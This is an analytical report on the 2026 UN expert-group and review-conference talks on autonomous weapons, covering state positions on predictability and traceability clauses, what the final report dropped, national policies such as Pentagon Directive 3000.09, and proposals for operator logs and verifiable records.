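That afternoon the group went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. The United Nations' transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows what each side wanted from 39(c):

| State | Position on 39(c) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Preferred to delete it, but would work on the wording | Objected to the terminology; wanted these measures tied to compliance with IHL |
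| Israel | Supported deletion | Unclear what standard the terms set, especially "traceable" |
| Türkiye | Wanted a qualifier on "predictable" too | Nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a learning system, or in a human operator |
| Pakistan | Keep it, with any qualifier | Users must be able to anticipate behaviour and effects; accountability depends on traceability |
| Switzerland | Keep it | A user who cannot predict effects cannot assess collateral damage |
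| Ireland, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Peru | Keep the concepts | Broad support, and a compromise already reached |

Türkiye's objection was fair and easy to meet, since Pakistan had said outright that it was not seeking absolute predictability. The American and Israeli objection that the terms were vague could also be answered, because a speaker from Nottingham University had offered definitions that afternoon. The speaker defined predictability, for example, as reliably anticipating a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. With more than a day left, better drafting could probably have dealt with most of the objections delegates raised in public. There is no record of what they said in the evening's closed consultations.

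The best case for dropping the clause came from a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security. The speaker argued on 2 September that predictability underpins the legal rules on proportionality and precautions, but that spreading its substance through the text would do more good than listing predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in one subparagraph. In the speaker's view, the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate already covered predictability, the testing clause covered much of reliability, and the requirement that people understand the weapon covered explainability. Only traceability was not properly covered elsewhere, so the speaker proposed adding a sentence saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, to let them review how a weapon had functioned.

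This would have been a sensible trade if the other clauses had stayed as they were and the sentence on logs had gone in.

### What was left in the final report

The group officially adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September. The meeting ended early on Saturday, after the chair had proposed on Friday evening to "stop the clock". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

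Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives the clearest account of what was removed from the drafts. The final report does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also omits design and development and ethical considerations, and refers only to IHL where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. The chair summarised what remained when he presented the report the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table compares these two accounts with the earlier drafts.

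| Subject | December 2025 text | Drafts of July and 3 September 2026 | Final report, according to the chair and Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable functioning | No clause | 39(c) | Removed |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited in paragraph 32 | Prohibitions remain; neither account mentions this one separately |
| Limits on area and duration; timely deactivation | "Should" | A paragraph of specific control measures | Control measures remain; neither account lists them |
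| Understanding the weapon | People understand its limits and effects | By September, its capabilities "can be understood" | Its use and anticipated effects "can be understood" |
| Testing | "Should", with realistic simulations | "Should", with the wording in dispute | Life-cycle measures to reduce risk remain; testing not mentioned |
| Understandable interfaces | "Should" | A paragraph of measures on responsibility | Measures on responsibility remain; interfaces not mentioned |
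| Applying the rules during design | "Must" | A separate paragraph | Removed |

The ban on effects that users cannot anticipate is the most important row and the one that needs the most caution. Human Rights Watch confirms that the report restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL, but that description fits the neighbouring ban on inherently unlawful weapons at least as well. The chair's general remarks don't establish that the December wording survived intact, and the paragraph numbering gives some reason to doubt it. The paragraph on legal reviews was number 38 on 3 September, but Türkiye called it 37 in a statement the next afternoon, so at least one earlier paragraph had been removed or merged. The United States had complained on 3 September that paragraphs 32 and 33 overlapped with their neighbours.

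The evidence for the clause on mission parameters is better. In the same statement, Türkiye referred to paragraph 36(d), which it understood to allow a weapon to act autonomously within parameters a person had already authorised. So some version of the clause was evidently still in the text a few hours before the vote.

According to an RBC-Ukraine article based mainly on reporting by The Guardian, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. This brief, second-hand description may refer to a December clause that would have required a human to assess the legal obligations raised by the weapon's selection and engagement of targets. That clause did not say when the assessment had to take place, so describing it as a check before each strike may overstate what it required.

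Removing the text on design may harm monitoring more than removing the word "predictable". An operator cannot add a data link, a stop command or a second camera view to a munition that engineers built without them. When Russia asked on 3 September to delete the paragraph as redundant, Brazil made this argument and said that compliance at every later stage depends on the design phase. Pakistan added that keeping the paragraph would do no harm if it really was redundant.

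The draft of 3 September had already shortened the clause on investigations. Under the December version, states were to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that might involve violations. The chair removed those three tasks to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs, and Britain pointed out that the sentence no longer specified what the mechanisms were for. The Utrecht speaker had wanted to add the sentence on logs to this paragraph.

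### What each side was after

The ICRC was ready to accept the July draft as a basis for negotiations, but asked for two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people, and a restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The December text had included the second in slightly different words. Removing it makes effects harder to foresee, because a civilian vehicle that soldiers have borrowed can return to civilian use.

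Supporters of a treaty accepted a weaker text because they wanted one that could go forward. Germany regretted the removal of a paragraph against making, buying or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but it joined the consensus and said for the record that it still considered the issue part of future negotiations. Norway called the 3 September draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that weakening it further would make agreement hard, but did not block the text when it was weakened further. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. By then 76 states supported negotiations on a treaty, including 70 members of the CCW, a majority of its membership.

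The United States wanted the text to say "must" only where it described a duty that states already have, and it wanted measures such as testing tied explicitly to compliance with IHL. This is a coherent legal view, but it means the elements can include anything new about monitoring only as advice. The United States also rejected a clause on reviewing weapons again after significant modifications. Such reviews matter for predictability because a software update can change what a weapon mistakes for a target.

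Russia objected more broadly. It wanted some instances of "should" and "must" softened to "are encouraged to", and it asked to delete a reference to rules of engagement because its forces do not use that concept. At the September meeting to prepare for the review conference, it said that human control is important for complying with IHL but that states should decide its specific forms and methods. Taken at face value, this position accepts human control as a principle but rules out a common standard for it. On the last day of the expert group, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were no longer sure they would reach any agreement.

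Türkiye's statement on 4 September deals most directly with supervision. Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard, and should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. This is one state's understanding and does not bind the others. It is also less restrictive than it sounds, because hardly anyone in this debate asks for constant direct control. An operator who looks at the road every ten minutes and examines each match is not exercising such control, so Türkiye could require all the checks that a busy road needs without contradicting its statement.

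Sri Lanka was more worried about the phrase "as feasible", which the 3 September draft had added to a paragraph on the factors that people should consider when they exercise judgement. It warned that in a very intense operation a force could declare monitoring unfeasible and let the software run unwatched. The word "feasible" is not a loophole by itself, since the treaty rules on precautions use it too. But those rules use it to qualify a duty to do everything practically possible, whereas the draft would have used it to qualify whether people had to consider the relevant factors at all, which they can nearly always do before launch.

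### The November conference

The expert group recommended that the CCW's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. In a joint appeal before the conference, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

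They did not succeed. Early on Saturday 21 November the conference agreed on a two-year mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference president confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

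Under the new mandate, the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The result could be a treaty, a political declaration, or nothing if one state withholds consent in 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, so the idea behind 39(c) is certain to come up again. Ireland had said in September that concepts missing from the elements could return later.

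Russia and the United States get most of the blame for the outcome, but RBC-Ukraine's article says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also preferred a non-binding agreement, while more than 100 states wanted new law. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks, whereas the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Many of the states that would have to change their weapons are therefore reluctant to accept binding rules, and a treaty without them would do little to change what operators see on their screens in the armies that matter most.

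### National rules

Some governments have adopted stricter rules at home than they would agree to at the UN talks in Geneva. The best-known example is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires realistic tests to show that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic operational environments, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. This amounts to requiring predictability, although the requirement does not use the word. It is also more demanding than 39(c), because the UN clause did not mention an enemy who is trying to make the weapon fail.

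The 2023 version keeps the 2012 time limit and also requires a weapon to stay within a geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot meet these limits must stop or ask the operator for further input. Its interface must still be readily understandable and report the system's status.

These rules bind the American armed forces, but the Pentagon can change them at any time. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend ships, vehicles and bases under an operator's supervision are generally exempt from that review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed in September.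 The 2023 wording stands until a new version replaces it, so anyone relying on it should check whether one has.

The directive is in tension with the American position in Geneva. It requires any AI in these weapons to follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which include being "traceable" and "reliable", two of the words that the United States did not want in an international text. This may not be hypocrisy, since a government can define a word in its own policy and change that policy later, while other governments would have a say in what the word means in an international text. But requiring AI to meet these standards weakens the claim that the terms are too vague to use.

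Britain's policy gives commanders more discretion. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, opposes weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life cycle. It also requires that AI systems be demonstrably reliable and that the relevant people appropriately understand the systems and their outputs. But it says human involvement can be either real-time supervision or setting the system's parameters beforehand, so a weapon that nobody watches after launch can comply.

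### Does any of this make an operator look?

Of these texts, the American directive comes closest to requiring the operator to monitor the weapon, because it requires the interface to report the system's status. The December text called for understandable interfaces but didn't specify what they should show. None of these texts requires the operator to monitor the surroundings, and the chair's account of the final elements doesn't suggest that those elements do either. A console could fully meet the directive's interface rule without showing the surroundings, which are half of what iPRAW thinks an operator needs to know about.

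None of them requires checks at regular points either. The directive requires a weapon to seek input when it is about to exceed a limit, and the December clause on mission parameters would have required a person's involvement when the weapon's instructions changed. If thirty buses turned on to a road inside the approved area and within the approved hours, neither provision would require a check. National procedures for approving targets fill part of this gap before launch, but after launch the force decides whether to make checks.

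Neither the chair nor Human Rights Watch describes any inspections in the elements. The December text offered little more than a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Inspecting the hardware would not help much, because a munition that waits for approval can look identical to one that strikes by itself. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned what a Russian drone was searching for only because its makers had left its computer unencrypted, a mistake they are unlikely to repeat.

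States could still verify some things. A government could invite observers to a test range, set a munition's search limit to 20 minutes, cut the link, and let them see whether it stops searching when the time runs out. This would show that the function exists, though not that every munition leaving the factory runs the same software.

Logs would show more about the checks themselves. A useful log would record the weapon's mode and position, when and through which source the operator last saw the area, what the software matched, and how the operator responded. Suppose a force claims that an operator checked eight weapons every ten minutes during a four-hour watch. That is 192 checks, which should take 144 minutes at 45 seconds each. If the log shows 192 checks lasting 4 seconds each, about 13 minutes in total, the operator was pressing a button without properly checking the weapons.

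A state could start keeping such logs without a treaty. Governments will not hand the logs to their rivals, and Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. But a force could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each log with a neutral body on the day of the attack, without revealing the log. If a court or an inquiry later obtained the log, the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it since. The fingerprint could not show that the weapon had recorded events accurately, so testers would have to check that separately.
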